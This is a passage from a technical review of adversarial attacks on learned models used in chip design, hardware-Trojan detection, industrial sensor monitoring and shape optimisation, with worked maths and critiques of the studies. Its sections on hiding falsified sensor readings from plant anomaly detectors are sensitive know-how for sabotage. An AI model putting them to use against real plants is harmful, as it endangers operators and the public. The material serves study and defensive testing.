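A gradient step first proposes a position $y_i$ for every cell, usually an illegal one. The program then looks for the closest point in the feasible set. It clips each proposal to the tile,

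$$z_i^* = \max\big(L_i, \min(y_i, U_i)\big)$$

and computes a gain for each cell:

$$\phi_i = (y_i - x_i)^2 - (y_i - z_i^*)^2$$

A cell's gain is how much the squared distance from the proposal shrinks if the cell moves as far as its tile allows. The $k$ cells with the highest gains move, and the others return to where they started.

Suppose the tiles are 10 micrometres wide and only one of three cells may move:

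| Cell | Tile | Original position | Proposed | Clipped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10–20 | 12 | 25 | 20 | 13² − 5² = 144 |
| B | 30–40 | 38 | 55 | 40 | 17² − 15² = 64 |
| C | 50–60 | 55 | 47 | 50 | 8² − 3² = 55 |

Cell A moves to 20, and B and C do not move. The move computed from the gradient was longest for B, but B reaches the edge of its tile after 2 micrometres.

The program repeats this for 100 steps from each of five random starting points and keeps the best result. The step size starts at two tile widths, so many of the chosen cells probably end up at the edge of their tile.

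### How far the predictions moved

Holtz and Cheng tested the attack on designs with about 20,000 to 62,000 cells, so 1% is roughly 200 to 620 cells. In one version, the attacker tries to lower the predicted congestion score, the average squared value of the predicted map. In the other, the attacker uses the correct congestion map and tries to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The table gives the results for a convolutional network, with error measured as normalised root-mean-square error and similarity as SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps.

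| Change to the placement | Predicted score | Error | Similarity to the true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.804 |
| Random 1% of cells | 0.012 | 0.042 | 0.797 |
| 1%, chosen to lower the score | 0.0012 | 0.079 | 0.626 |
| 5%, chosen to lower the score | 0.0011 | 0.095 | 0.515 |
| 1%, chosen to raise the error | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.453 |
| 5%, chosen to raise the error | 0.011 | 0.147 | 0.433 |

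Moving 1% of the cells cut the score by 88%. Moving random cells as far as their tiles allowed barely affected the prediction, so the attack succeeded because of the search. The lithography experiments lacked this kind of control. When the attacker raised the error instead, the network predicted about as much congestion as before, but in the wrong places. A graph neural network, which reads the circuit as a set of connected nodes, was similarly easy to fool, and its score fell from 0.011 to 0.0013.

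Holtz and Cheng also say that the attacked predictions fail an accepted quality standard, which requires an error below 0.2 and a similarity above 0.8. This argument is weaker because the average error stayed below 0.2 in every test. They instead report that 60% of layouts had an error above 0.15. The similarity fails the standard, but it barely passed before the attack, and random moves were enough to push it below 0.8. The drop in similarity from 0.80 to 0.45 is better evidence than the failed threshold.

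### Whether the moved cells form a legal placement

The paper calls these changes valid and says they are guaranteed not to alter the global routing. The feasible set limits how many cells move and keeps each cell in its tile, but it allows cells to overlap and doesn't require them to line up with rows.

A real placement has to meet both conditions. Standard cells sit in rows, and *Row-Based Layout Synthesis for Analog Circuits Using Height-Quantized Primitives* (2026) expresses the overlap rule by requiring that, in every pair of blocks, one is to the left of, to the right of, below or above the other. Even an empty spot in a row may be unusable. *CU-3D* (2026), a design flow for stacked chips, allows a new cell only at positions that are legal in the row and have access to both power supply lines.

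Suppose the positions in the example above mark the left edge of each cell, A is 2 micrometres wide, and another cell occupies 19 to 22. After the attack, A covers 20 to 22 and overlaps that cell. Overlaps like this are likely in the test designs, where cells fill 70% to 90% of the available area.

Placement programs often produce overlaps at an intermediate stage. *qLevelPlace* (2026), a placement method for superconducting circuits, treats its optimised positions as targets and then runs a legalisation step to remove the overlaps. An attacker could do the same, but removing the overlap may change the model's answer back. If the step puts A at 17, just before the other cell, A ends up 3 micrometres short of where the attacker wanted it. If it leaves A at 20 and pushes the other cell to 22, that cell's left edge moves into the next tile, and the argument about global routing no longer applies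 to that cell.

A cell's width can put it in the wrong tile even when it has no neighbour. With A's left edge at 20, the whole cell and its pins lie in the tile from 20 to 30. To keep A in its own tile, its left edge would have to be limited to 18. The feasible set has separate bounds for each cell, so they could include this margin, but Holtz and Cheng describe them only as the limits of the tile.

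They do not describe legalising the changed placements or rerunning the router on them, so the guarantee rests on the argument about tiles, which is reasonable for an idealised router. But the correct answers in their data came from Innovus, a commercial tool, and they list pin access among the things that a global router has to manage. Pin access depends on exact positions. Detailed routing depends on them even more, and *Towards Machine Learning for Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2022) treats congestion in global and detailed routing as separate prediction targets, so at best the result covers only global congestion.

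A tester could settle this by legalising each changed placement, recomputing the maps, confirming that the model is still fooled and running the same router on both versions. For its own layouts, *CU-3D* goes further by checking the design rules and the signal and power connections after routing, then reloading the layout in a new session and checking it again. An 88% drop leaves room for some loss, so I would not be surprised if a legal version of the attack exists, but the published figures measure only raw success.

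A placement program could also exploit this weakness by accident, as optimisers do with other surrogates. The researchers who built the convolutional network also worked out how its congestion score changes with each cell's position. A placement program needs this information to lower the score, which is the same score the attack lowers. The program could then report a large improvement after moving cells within their tiles, even though the global routing hasn't changed.

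### Why a netlist is harder to alter

Hasegawa, Hidano and colleagues (2022), in *R-HTDetector*, study models that detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a block bought from another company. The detector classifies each net using 51 numerical features, such as how many flip-flops lie within one to five levels of logic and how far away the nearest one is. Hasegawa's team say that extracting these features is irreversible and that reproducing a circuit from them is extremely difficult, so they reject attacks that change the features directly.

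The features depend on one another. The count of flip-flops within two levels includes those within one level, so it can't be smaller than the one-level count. If the nearest flip-flop on the input side is three levels away, the input-side counts for one and two levels must both be zero. An attack that adjusts each number separately soon breaks these relations. Even if the numbers for one net are consistent, they must also agree with those of its neighbours, because the same flip-flop appears in the counts for many nets.

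Attacks on graph models often add or delete edges, which in a netlist are wires. If an attacker deletes the wire from $b$ to a gate that computes "$a$ and $b$", the gate has an unconnected input. Connecting that input to $a$ instead makes the gate output $a$, which is wrong when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. Adding a third input wire to a two-input gate requires a pin that doesn't exist. *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (2026) reports that hiding random parts of a circuit graph during training can also break its logical equivalence to the original.

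Hasegawa and colleagues therefore allow only replacements from a fixed list of 16 patterns, which are meant to leave the logic unchanged. They report no formal check of the finished circuits. They acknowledge that one pattern is not strictly equivalent and allow it only in Trojans that don't need strict operating conditions. A separate check would be particularly useful for that pattern.

On average, an ordinary detector found 75.2% of the Trojan nets before the replacements and between 42.2% and 50.2% afterwards, depending on the attacker's objective. Part of this drop may come from how the nets are counted. In one circuit, the detector found all 36 Trojan nets before the change and 78.3% afterwards. Replacing one gate with several adds nets, and the percentages for the changed circuit fit a total of 46, of which 78.3% is 36. The detector may therefore have found as many Trojan nets as before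 and missed only the 10 added ones.

### Proving that two circuits compute the same function

Equivalence checking can show whether a rewritten circuit still computes the same function. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, explain the usual construction, called a miter. It feeds the same inputs to both circuits, compares each pair of outputs with an exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 if they differ, and combines the results:

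$$z = \bigvee_{j=1}^{m} \big(y_j \oplus y'_j\big)$$

Here $y_j$ and $y'_j$ are the $j$-th outputs of the two circuits, and $z$ is 1 if any pair differs. A program called a SAT solver then searches for an input that makes $z$ equal to 1. If it finds one, the circuits disagree on that input. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) calls this the de facto method.

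Take two gates that both compute "$a$ and $b$", with outputs $c$ and $d$. The solver represents the first gate by three conditions that must all hold:

$$(a \lor \lnot c), \quad (b \lor \lnot c), \quad (\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c)$$

The second gate has the same conditions with $d$ in place of $c$. To look for a disagreement, the solver adds $(c \lor d)$ and $(\lnot c \lor \lnot d)$, which together require exactly one output to be 1. Whichever output that is, its gate's first two conditions force $a$ and $b$ to be 1. The third condition of each gate then forces both outputs to be 1, which contradicts $(\lnot c \lor \lnot d)$, so no input can make the gates disagree. For a large circuit, the proof is a long chain of such steps, and another program can check each one.

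If the second gate has lost its connection to $b$ and outputs $a$, the solver finds the disagreement at $a = 1$, $b = 0$.

Simulating random inputs gives much weaker evidence. If two circuits differ only when a 32-bit input has one particular value, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding the difference. Shen and colleagues make this point about Trojans, which often activate only under rare conditions.

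The method above covers combinational circuits, whose outputs depend only on the current inputs. For circuits with memory, the checker must also match the stored states or compare behaviour over successive clock cycles. Some problems are too hard for a solver to finish. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes specialised solvers that return "unknown" when they reach a limit, and a tester should count those cases as unverified.

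The result also depends on which circuit is the reference. If a rewritten circuit is equivalent to the infected original, the Trojan's logic still works, so one proof covers both the function and the true outcome, which needed separate tests for a chip layout. If the block is equivalent to a clean specification, it contains no Trojan that changes the logic. A buyer who has such a specification can run this check and rely less on a learned detector. Shen and colleagues designed a protocol that lets a vendor prove equivalence to a public specification without revealing the design, apart from some information about the sizes of the design and the proof.

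### What NetDeTox verifies and what it costs

*NetDeTox* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) rewrites netlists to fool three kinds of graph neural network: one that detects copied designs, one that identifies what each part of a circuit does, and one that recovers the secret key of a locked circuit. A language model plans each rewrite, and ABC, an academic synthesis tool, carries it out. The program rejects any rewrite that causes syntax errors or faulty connections, or that changes the circuit's function.

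The paper doesn't name the equivalence checker or say whether the functional test is a proof or a simulation, so the strength of the check is unclear. The rewritten circuits are probably equivalent to the originals, because synthesis tools are designed to preserve logic and the language model doesn't write the gates itself. *DeepRTL2* (2025) does name its checker, the open-source tool Yosys. GPT-4o was asked to rewrite circuit descriptions without changing their function, and Yosys then classified each result as equivalent, inequivalent or a syntax error. Some of the rewritten circuits in the dataset are not equivalent, so instructing the model to preserve function was not enough.

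Wang and colleagues measured how much the chip area changed with six different language models:

| Task of the attacked model | Change in area | Results smaller than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a secret key | +9.2% to +144.5% | 0 of 24 |
| Detecting copied designs | −26.8% to +228.9% | 47 of 186 |
| Identifying a circuit's parts | −3.2% to +93.1% | 2 of 144 |

They state that the area fell in 41.9% of the cases in the copy-detection test. This matches the 13 of 31 circuit versions for which at least one of the six language models produced a smaller circuit. Only 25% of the 186 individual results were smaller, and all but one of these came from versions of a single circuit, c880.

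In the key-recovery test, the paper reports an average area increase of about 55% across all six language models, compared with 83% for an earlier attack, AttackGNN. Even with the smaller increase, the circuit may no longer fit the space reserved for it, and its new cells still need a legal placement and routing.

The cost figures don't include timing. A signal that passes through more gates may arrive too late for the clock, and a proof of logical equivalence doesn't cover this. A claim that a rewritten circuit is realisable therefore needs a timing analysis as well as the proof.

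## Sensor readings that must obey physical laws

A running plant produces new sensor readings every few seconds, and physical laws tie them together. Water that enters a pipe junction has to leave it, and the level in a tank follows from its earlier level and the flows since then. Operators train anomaly detectors on such readings to notice faults and sabotage. Someone can create an adversarial input to a detector by disturbing the plant itself or by falsifying readings on their way to the detector. In the first case, the readings are genuine, and the plant must be able to reach the state they describe. In the second, the altered and unaltered readings together must describe a state that could occur.

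The true outcome is often easier to establish for falsified readings than for a chip layout. A failing pump keeps failing whatever readings the detector receives, so "normal" is still the wrong answer. This does not hold if a controller acts on the false readings, because the plant then changes too, or if the detector's job is to spot false data. In the second case, an attacker who adjusts falsified readings until they look normal may restore the true ones, much as an assist feature can repair a hotspot. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about power grids, that the adjustment should not greatly alter the physical impact of the attack it hides.

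### Changes that keep a balance closed

Take a junction with one inflow and two outflows, each with a meter. The readings are $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$, and the law is $x_1 - x_2 - x_3 = 0$. In the general form $Ax = b$, this is $A = (1, -1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. If the true readings satisfy the law and the altered readings $x + d$ do too, then subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$Ad = 0$$

Suppose a gradient attack proposes raising the inflow reading by 3, so $d = (3, 0, 0)$. Then $Ad = 3$, and the balance no longer closes. The nearest change that keeps it closed is the projection

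$$d' = d - A^T(AA^T)^{-1}Ad$$

Here $AA^T = 3$, so $(AA^T)^{-1}Ad = 1$, and subtracting $(1, -1, -1)$ from $(3, 0, 0)$ leaves $(2, 1, 1)$. If the true meter readings are 10, 6 and 4, the altered readings are 12, 7 and 5. As with any projection, the attacker then has to run the detector again.

### Sensors the attacker cannot reach

If the attacker can alter only the inflow reading, the change has the form $(d_1, 0, 0)$, and the law requires $d_1 = 0$, so no attack is possible. Projecting first and then setting the changes the attacker can't make to zero doesn't help, since $(2, 1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0, 0)$ and the balance is off by 2.

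The correct method keeps only the columns of $A$ that belong to sensors the attacker can alter. If the attacker controls the inflow and first outflow sensors, that leaves $A_C = (1, -1)$, and the projection turns $(3, 0)$ into $(1.5, 1.5)$. An attacker with $r$ sensors has $r - \operatorname{rank}(A_C)$ independent ways to change their readings without violating the constraints. At this junction, that means two ways with all three sensors, one with two, and none with one. A tester can calculate this number before running any attack and use it to see where another meter would help. For example, a second inflow meter that the attacker can't reach fixes the inflow reading, so someone who controls the three original meters can only shift reported flow between the two outflows.

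Real meters never agree exactly, so operators accept a small imbalance, $|Ax - b| \le \tau$, which makes small attacks possible. If $\tau$ is 0.3 and measured inflow already exceeds measured outflow by 0.1, an attacker who controls only the inflow sensor can raise its reading by up to 0.2 or lower it by up to 0.4.

*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) states as a theorem that, in practice, an attacker can always find a change consistent with the physical laws. It argues that if the laws allowed no change, the altered sensors would always show the same values, and nobody installs a sensor to measure a constant. The inflow meter is a counterexample, because its reading varies all day but must always equal the sum of two readings the attacker can't alter.

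The paper's appendix gives a more careful condition, from earlier work on power grids. If $m$ meters measure a system whose state has $n$ unknowns, a consistent attack always exists when the attacker controls more than $m - n$ meters. At the junction, the two outflows determine the whole state, so $n = 2$. With $m = 3$ meters, $m - n = 1$, and any two meters are enough.

### Limits, tanks and earlier readings

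Many physical limits are inequalities, $Gx \le h$, and a change $d$ is then allowed if $Gd \le h - Gx$. If the junction has a third outflow with no meter, the inflow must be at least the sum of the two measured outflows. With readings of 10, 6 and 3, an attacker who controls only the inflow sensor can lower its reading by up to 1 or raise it as far as the pipe's capacity permits, which would be impossible if the third outflow were metered.

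Valves and pumps add rules that relate their state, such as open or closed, to numeric sensor readings. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of anomaly detection, gives the example of a valve whose state must match particular sensor readings. If the valve is closed, for instance, the flow through it should be zero.

Time adds more laws. For a tank with surface area $S$,

$$L_{t+1} = L_t + \frac{\Delta t}{S}\,(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})$$

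where $L$ is the level and $\Delta t$ is the time between readings. Suppose someone reports the inflow as 0.5 litres per second too high, and a check on single readings tolerates an error of 1. The false reading passes every time. But after an hour, the reported flows imply 1,800 litres of water that isn't there, and in a tank of 10 square metres, the level sensor reads 18 centimetres lower than it should. If the level check tolerates 5 centimetres, it raises an alarm after about 17 minutes. The algebra is the same as before, with the readings from successive times joined into one long vector $x$.

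If a law is nonlinear, altered readings can satisfy its linear approximation and still violate the law. For example, if the pressure drop across a pipe is $kq^2$ and someone raises the flow reading $q$ from 2 to 3, the drop must go from $4k$ to $9k$, but a linear approximation at $q = 2$ gives $8k$. For nonlinear laws, Li and colleagues suggest choosing some readings freely and calculating the rest from them, which works only if the law can be solved for the rest.

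### Power-grid and water-treatment readings

For linear laws, Li and colleagues use a similar substitution instead of a projection. Their search follows the gradient for some readings, called free, and computes the others from the law, so the result depends on which readings are free. If the gradient is $(3, 0, 0)$ and the two outflows are free, neither outflow changes, so the inflow doesn't either and the search stops. If the inflow and the first outflow are free, the search moves along $(3, 0, 3)$. Projecting onto a linear law only requires the set of consistent readings to be convex, which it always is. Li and colleagues reject projection because neural networks are not convex functions, but projection doesn't require them to be.

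Their first experiment uses simulated readings from a standard test grid with 39 nodes and 46 lines. A grid operator estimates the network's state $x$ from the meter readings $z = Hx + e$, where $e$ is measurement error, and rejects readings that fit the estimate $\hat{x}$ badly:

$$\|z - H\hat{x}\| > \tau$$

False data of the form $a = Hc$ passes this test because the operator mistakes it for a real shift $c$ in the state. At the junction, the state is the pair of outflows, and raising both by 1 gives the change $(2, 1, 1)$ found above.

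Li's team trained a neural network to catch such false data, and it was 98.3% accurate on ordinary test data. The attacker, who controlled 10, 13 or 15 readings, then added a second change, also consistent with the grid's physical laws, to make the network classify the data as normal. If the operator uses only the 46 line readings, and the state has 38 unknowns (one node serves as the reference), a consistent attack always exists for an attacker who controls any nine readings. The experiment therefore never tests an attacker who controls so few readings that a consistent attack might not exist.

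The second experiment uses records from SWaT, a small but fully working water-treatment plant in Singapore with 25 sensors. The rules cover seven flow meters. One flow can't exceed another, two meters must agree within 0.0403, and two sums of flows must agree within 0.153. Li's team set both tolerances at twice the largest difference in the data.

In the table, the white-box attacker has the detector and sees every reading. The black-box attacker sees only the readings they control and trains a substitute network on similar data, without querying the detector. The unconstrained attacker, who ignores the physical laws, escaped detection every time. Size is the length of the vector of false data.

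| Data | Readings altered | Detected, white-box | Detected, black-box | Size, unconstrained | Size, white-box | Size, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 10 | 0% | 14.4% | 4,077 | 2,528 | 1,843 |
| Power grid | 13 | 0% | 4.3% | 8,404 | 4,984 | 4,787 |
| Power grid | 15 | 0% | 28.1% | 7,979 | 7,029 | 9,079 |
| Water | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 3.24 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Water | 5 | 0% | 2.3% | 2.85 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
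| Water | 7 | 2% | 1.1% | 4.31 | 1.05 | 0.41 |

The physical laws hardly reduced the white-box attacker's success, but they limited how much false data got through. In the water experiment, the white-box attacker injected about a quarter as much as the unconstrained one, and the black-box attacker injected about a tenth as much. These amounts also depend on the search settings, since in one power-grid case the black-box attacker injected more than the unconstrained one.

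An attacker who saw all the readings but lacked the detector did worse than the black-box attacker in five of the six cases. With seven flow meters, the detector caught 89.3% of this attacker's readings. The black-box attacker probably did better because it had to find a change that works for many possible values of the unseen sensors, which made the change less specific to the substitute network.

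The water results provide little evidence about whether an attack could hide a real fault. Li's team made the anomalous records by adding random noise to readings from normal operation, although SWaT also provides records of actual attacks. The plant was running properly in every test record, so the false readings that the detector missed weren't hiding a physical problem. The rules also leave out the tanks, and nobody checked whether the altered flows agreed with the level sensors, a comparison that exposes small errors over time.

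### What an autoencoder learns about a plant

An attacker who doesn't know the laws can try to learn them from data. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and one trained only on normal readings tends to make abnormal readings look normal. Li's team tried this method on the power grid as a comparison, and the detector caught none of the resulting inputs. But over 90% of them still broke the grid's physical constraints, and Li and colleagues say the operator's ordinary residual test would remove these. Counting only inputs that satisfy the constraints lowers the success rate from 100% to below 10%. The false data was also only 14% to 26% as large as the unconstrained attacker's, so the autoencoder had probably undone much of the original falsification.

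An autoencoder can be accurate on average and still violate a balance. For example, the first of three readings may have to equal the sum of the other two. If the autoencoder returns 10.1, 5.9 and 3.9 for true readings of 10, 6 and 4, the mean squared error is 0.01, but the errors add up to an imbalance of 0.3, which fails a test with a tolerance of 0.2. Projecting the output onto the known law would fix this, provided the attacker can alter all the sensors involved and the detector still classifies the result as normal.

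### Why replayed readings give an attack away

The autoencoder method comes from Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. The detector they attacked is also an autoencoder, and it raises an alarm when it reproduces the current readings unusually badly.

They compared three ways to hide a physical anomaly. A replay attack substitutes readings recorded at the same time of day on an earlier date. A white-box search repeatedly changes the reading that the detector reproduces worst, keeping each changed reading within its normal range. The third method passes the readings through the attacker's own autoencoder. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of anomalous time steps it flags, so lower is better for the attacker.

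| Data | Readings altered | Replay | White-box search | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated water network (recall 0.60 without concealment) | All 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| | 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| WADI, a real water-distribution testbed (0.68) | All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| | 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

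Replay works best when the attacker controls every reading, because the recording is a state that really occurred. A partial replay mixes two states. Suppose a junction had an inflow of 8 and outflows of 5 and 3 yesterday, and has an inflow of 10 and outflows of 6 and 4 today. Replaying only the inflow gives 8 in and 10 out, so the balance is off by 2. On the simulated network, replaying 25 of the 43 readings made the anomaly more obvious than replaying none.

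Replaying only some of the readings can lower the detector's recall. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails, and raises recall, if the attacker can alter fewer than 95% of the readings, which is too strong as a general rule. In the real testbed's data, replaying ten or fewer of the 82 readings lowered recall, and so did replaying 70. In another test on the simulated network, an attacker who controlled only the sensors connected to one industrial controller used replay to cut recall to 0.36. Whether a partial replay is consistent depends on which physical laws link the replayed sensors to the live ones. The subsets in the table also favour the attacker, since they contain the readings that the unconstrained attacks changed most often.

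The paper says that its two new attacks don't violate the physical correlations, but its evidence is that the detectors raised fewer alarms, which is what the attacks were designed to achieve. Neither keeping each reading in its normal range nor fooling an autoencoder ensures that the water balances close, and the paper reports no separate check that they do. Given what Li's team found on the power grid, the altered readings need such a check.

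### The testbed demonstration

Erba's team also ran the attacks live on WADI. They recorded 15 hours of normal operation from 62 sensors and installed the detector. Then they manipulated pumps and valves in five ways, for 1 to 22 minutes each, while a program altered the sensor values in real time. The detector classified all five manipulations as normal under both the white-box search and the autoencoder. It had also missed one of the five without concealment, so concealment made a difference in only four.

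These tests are better evidence than recorded data because the researchers caused the anomalies and knew the true outcome. They also show that an attacker can compute the false readings fast enough, because the autoencoder needed about 5 milliseconds and the sensors reported every 10 seconds. But the attacker could alter every sensor, and the team simulated replacing the values. The tests therefore don't show that an attacker who controls only a few sensors could do the same, or that the readings would pass a mass-balance test.

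### How much protection a physical law gives

Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, measured how far a conservation law limits the damage from false readings. Their sensors count pedestrians in Melbourne, but the law is the same as for water: people who walk into a street junction must leave it, apart from those who enter or leave buildings and stations. They searched for the most harmful undetected attack on two detectors, one that used the law and one that didn't, and calculated

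$$M = 1 - \frac{\text{worst damage with the law}}{\text{worst damage without it}}$$

With one falsified counter, $M$ was 0.54, so the law cut the damage by about half. With a third of the counters falsified, $M$ was only 0.19. Counting independent changes would not have predicted this decline, because the law could remove at most about 41% of them in either case. Some changes evidently do much more damage than others. These values of $M$ are estimates, since a search may miss the worst attack.

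A plant can have gaps in its instruments, so known rules can miss attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of SWaT in which rules mined from plant data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks. The others affected stages without meters or stayed within normal noise. *SRLR* (2025), which recovers control rules for the same kind of plant, found that some sensors have no fixed relation to any pump or valve, so it can only check their range. Readings that pass every known rule may therefore still be physically impossible. *PIA* (2026) derives relations between signals from the plant's documentation to find more rules, because a capable attacker can keep each altered signal within its normal range.

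### From a simulator to a real plant

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) applied the same set of disturbances to recorded data from two processes. One is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant whose main units are a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper (*Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, 2025). The other is a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Each of the 11 detectors was allowed about three false alarms a day.

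One disturbance moves related channels together so that their physical relation still holds. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged.

| Type of detector | Simulator | Real plant |
|---|---|---|
| Classical statistics | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural networks | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Dependencies between channels | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Causal models | 0.83 | 0.09 |

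Preserving a few relations didn't hide the change from the classical detectors. The altered values may have been too far from normal, or may have broken other relations that the disturbance ignored. The drop for the other detectors means that testing only on the simulator would have badly overstated how well they protect the real plant.

No type of detector flagged any replayed readings on either process. Blakely's recordings come from normal operation, and the real plant was in a steady state for 96.4% of the recorded segments. Replaying an earlier steady state over a similar one produces little inconsistency, and there was no fault for the replay to hide, so this result does not necessarily contradict Erba's.

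Blakely calls a disturbance "admissible" if each channel stays within its own range, but says this doesn't show that the plant could reach that state. The junction readings of 10, 3 and 3 litres per second could each be normal, but together they leave 4 litres per second unaccounted for. Blakely's disturbances also aren't tuned to any detector, so a real attacker might do better.

Another problem is that the program edits existing data, so when it alters a valve command, the later flows and temperatures stay the same and no controller responds. For the chemical plant, a tester could avoid this by running the simulator with the altered command and letting the controllers react. The readings would then obey all of the simulator's equations, including the nonlinear ones, and the tester could check whether the detector still misses the disturbance.

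## Part shapes that exploit a learned simulator

Even without an attacker, a design optimiser can exploit a surrogate's errors by following the surrogate's gradient as it changes a part's shape. An engineer wants large changes, unlike an image attacker, who keeps every change below $\epsilon$, so the search may continue until the shape no longer resembles anything in the surrogate's training data.

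Suppose $s$ describes how sharply the rear of a car tapers, and the true drag coefficient is $0.30 - 0.02s + 0.01s^2$. The training cars all have $s$ between 0 and 0.5, and the surrogate has learned the straight line $0.30 - 0.02s$. Its error never exceeds 0.0025 in that range, so it predicts held-out cars there well. If an optimiser follows the line from $s = 0$ to $s = 3$, the predicted drag coefficient falls by 20% to 0.24. The true coefficient at $s = 3$ is 0.33, which is 10% higher than at $s = 0$.

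Errors in the surrogate's slope matter too, as *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) points out. Adding a ripple of $0.001\sin(100s)$ to the prediction changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 0.1, five times the slope of the line, so the optimiser would get stuck in the nearest trough.

A surrogate's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy at the optimum. *ShapeBench* (2026), a test suite for aerodynamic design, compares a surrogate for wing sections with a more detailed simulator. The surrogate's average drag error is as low as 0.37% when the air follows the wing's surface. But its lift-to-drag ratio was off by about 9% for the design with the best predicted ratio, and by up to 18% for some designs the search tried. Dividing lift by drag amplifies the errors, which accounts for part of the difference.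 The search had also reached the edge of the region where the surrogate is reliable.

### Three ways for an optimised shape to fail

| Failure | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid solid | The surface has holes or passes through itself | A geometry check, or a simulator that cannot build a mesh around the shape |
| Overrated shape | The solid is sound, but its drag is higher than predicted | A simulation |
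| Unbuildable shape | The simulation confirms the low drag, but no available process can make the part | A check against the limits of a manufacturing process |

A shape can pass all these checks and still be useless, because an objective such as low drag doesn't require a car to have wheels. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*, an EPFL study, tests optimisers on reducing the volume of a chair. The program calculates the volume directly from the shape, so there is no learned prediction to exploit. Even so, several optimisers removed legs or left parts floating in the air.

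### How a search drifts away from valid shapes

The EPFL team represents a car by a latent code, a list of numbers that a network called a decoder turns into a surface. The optimiser changes the code $z$ by repeating

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z\, O(D(z))$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $O$ is the predicted drag and $\eta$ sets the step size. The decoder produces some surface for almost any code, but the surface is a plausible car only if the code resembles those of real cars.

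Each car's code has 2,048 numbers, and the team trained the decoder on 836 cars. Since 836 points span at most 835 dimensions, the training cars don't vary at all along more than half of the independent directions. The drag gradient doesn't prevent the search from moving in those directions. The paper calls the result manifold drift, where the manifold is the thin region of codes that give valid shapes.

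The chair test supports this explanation. With a code of 256 numbers and 2,419 training chairs, all the methods behaved similarly and drift was not a serious problem. When the code had 2,048 numbers, most methods produced much worse shapes as the volume target became stricter. The two decoders also differ in design, so code length may not be the only cause.

### Pulling the shape back

The EPFL method alternates between lowering the drag and correcting the shape. The correction uses flow matching, a way of training a network to turn random noise into realistic data. During training, the program mixes a real code $x_1$ with noise $x_0$,

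$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

and the network learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from the mixture. To generate a new code, the program starts from pure noise at $t = 0$ and follows the predicted directions to $t = 1$.

To correct a car, the program needs only the last part of this path. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Take 20 gradient steps to lower the predicted drag.
2. Mix the resulting code with noise, in the proportions 80% code and 20% noise.
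3. Follow the network's directions from $t = 0.8$ to $t = 1$ in 20 small steps, giving the network the drag that the gradient steps reached.

Suppose a code has two numbers and the second is 0 for every valid shape. The gradient steps move the code from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.4). Mixing scales this to (1.2, 0.32) and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. In training, a second number such as 0.32 at this stage was always noise, so the network removes it and ends near (1.5, 0). If the second number had drifted to 4, mixing would leave it at about 3.2, or 16 standard deviations from 0. Such a value would almost never have appeared in training, so the network's correction could be wrong. This is a good reason to correct often instead of once at the end.

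Giving the network the drag value stops it from changing the shape back to that of an ordinary car and undoing the improvement. In the chair test, where the network received the volume instead, every chair reached a 70% reduction within 1,000 rounds, whereas 30% did not when the network lacked this information.

This is an approximate projection, in the sense used earlier for enforcing constraints. It moves the shape towards the training examples instead of applying a set of written rules, so it does not guarantee a valid solid.

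### Twenty cars per method in OpenFOAM

The surrogate is a network that predicts the air pressure at each point of the car's surface. The program adds up the pressure's backward push to get the drag. The surrogate was trained on data from OpenFOAM, an open-source flow simulator. The researchers took 20 cars from each of six optimisation methods, all optimised until the surrogate predicted a 30% drag cut, and simulated them in OpenFOAM.

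The table covers four of the methods. The last column gives the distance between pictures of 100 optimised cars and pictures of real cars from the collection. A lower distance means the optimised cars look more realistic.

| Method | True drag cut | Surrogate's average error in the drag coefficient | Distance from real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching guided by drag, without gradient descent | 20.63% | 0.052 | 100.2 |
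| ICTM (guided flow with extra correction terms) | 20.98% | 0.049 | 101.7 |
| SGO (gradient descent with a learned penalty for implausible shapes) | 19.27% | 0.045 | 107.7 |
| EPFL's alternating method | 17.35% | 0.041 | 89.1 |

Plain gradient descent gave a surrogate error of 0.048 and a distance of 106.3. D-Flow, which optimises the noise that a flow network turns into the car, gave the largest values of any method, at 0.061 and 108.8.

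EPFL's cars do have lower drag in the OpenFOAM simulator, but the reduction is little more than half of what the surrogate predicted. The paper attributes the gap partly to ordinary surrogate error and partly to the surrogate predicting only pressure drag, while OpenFOAM's total also includes the friction of air along the surface.

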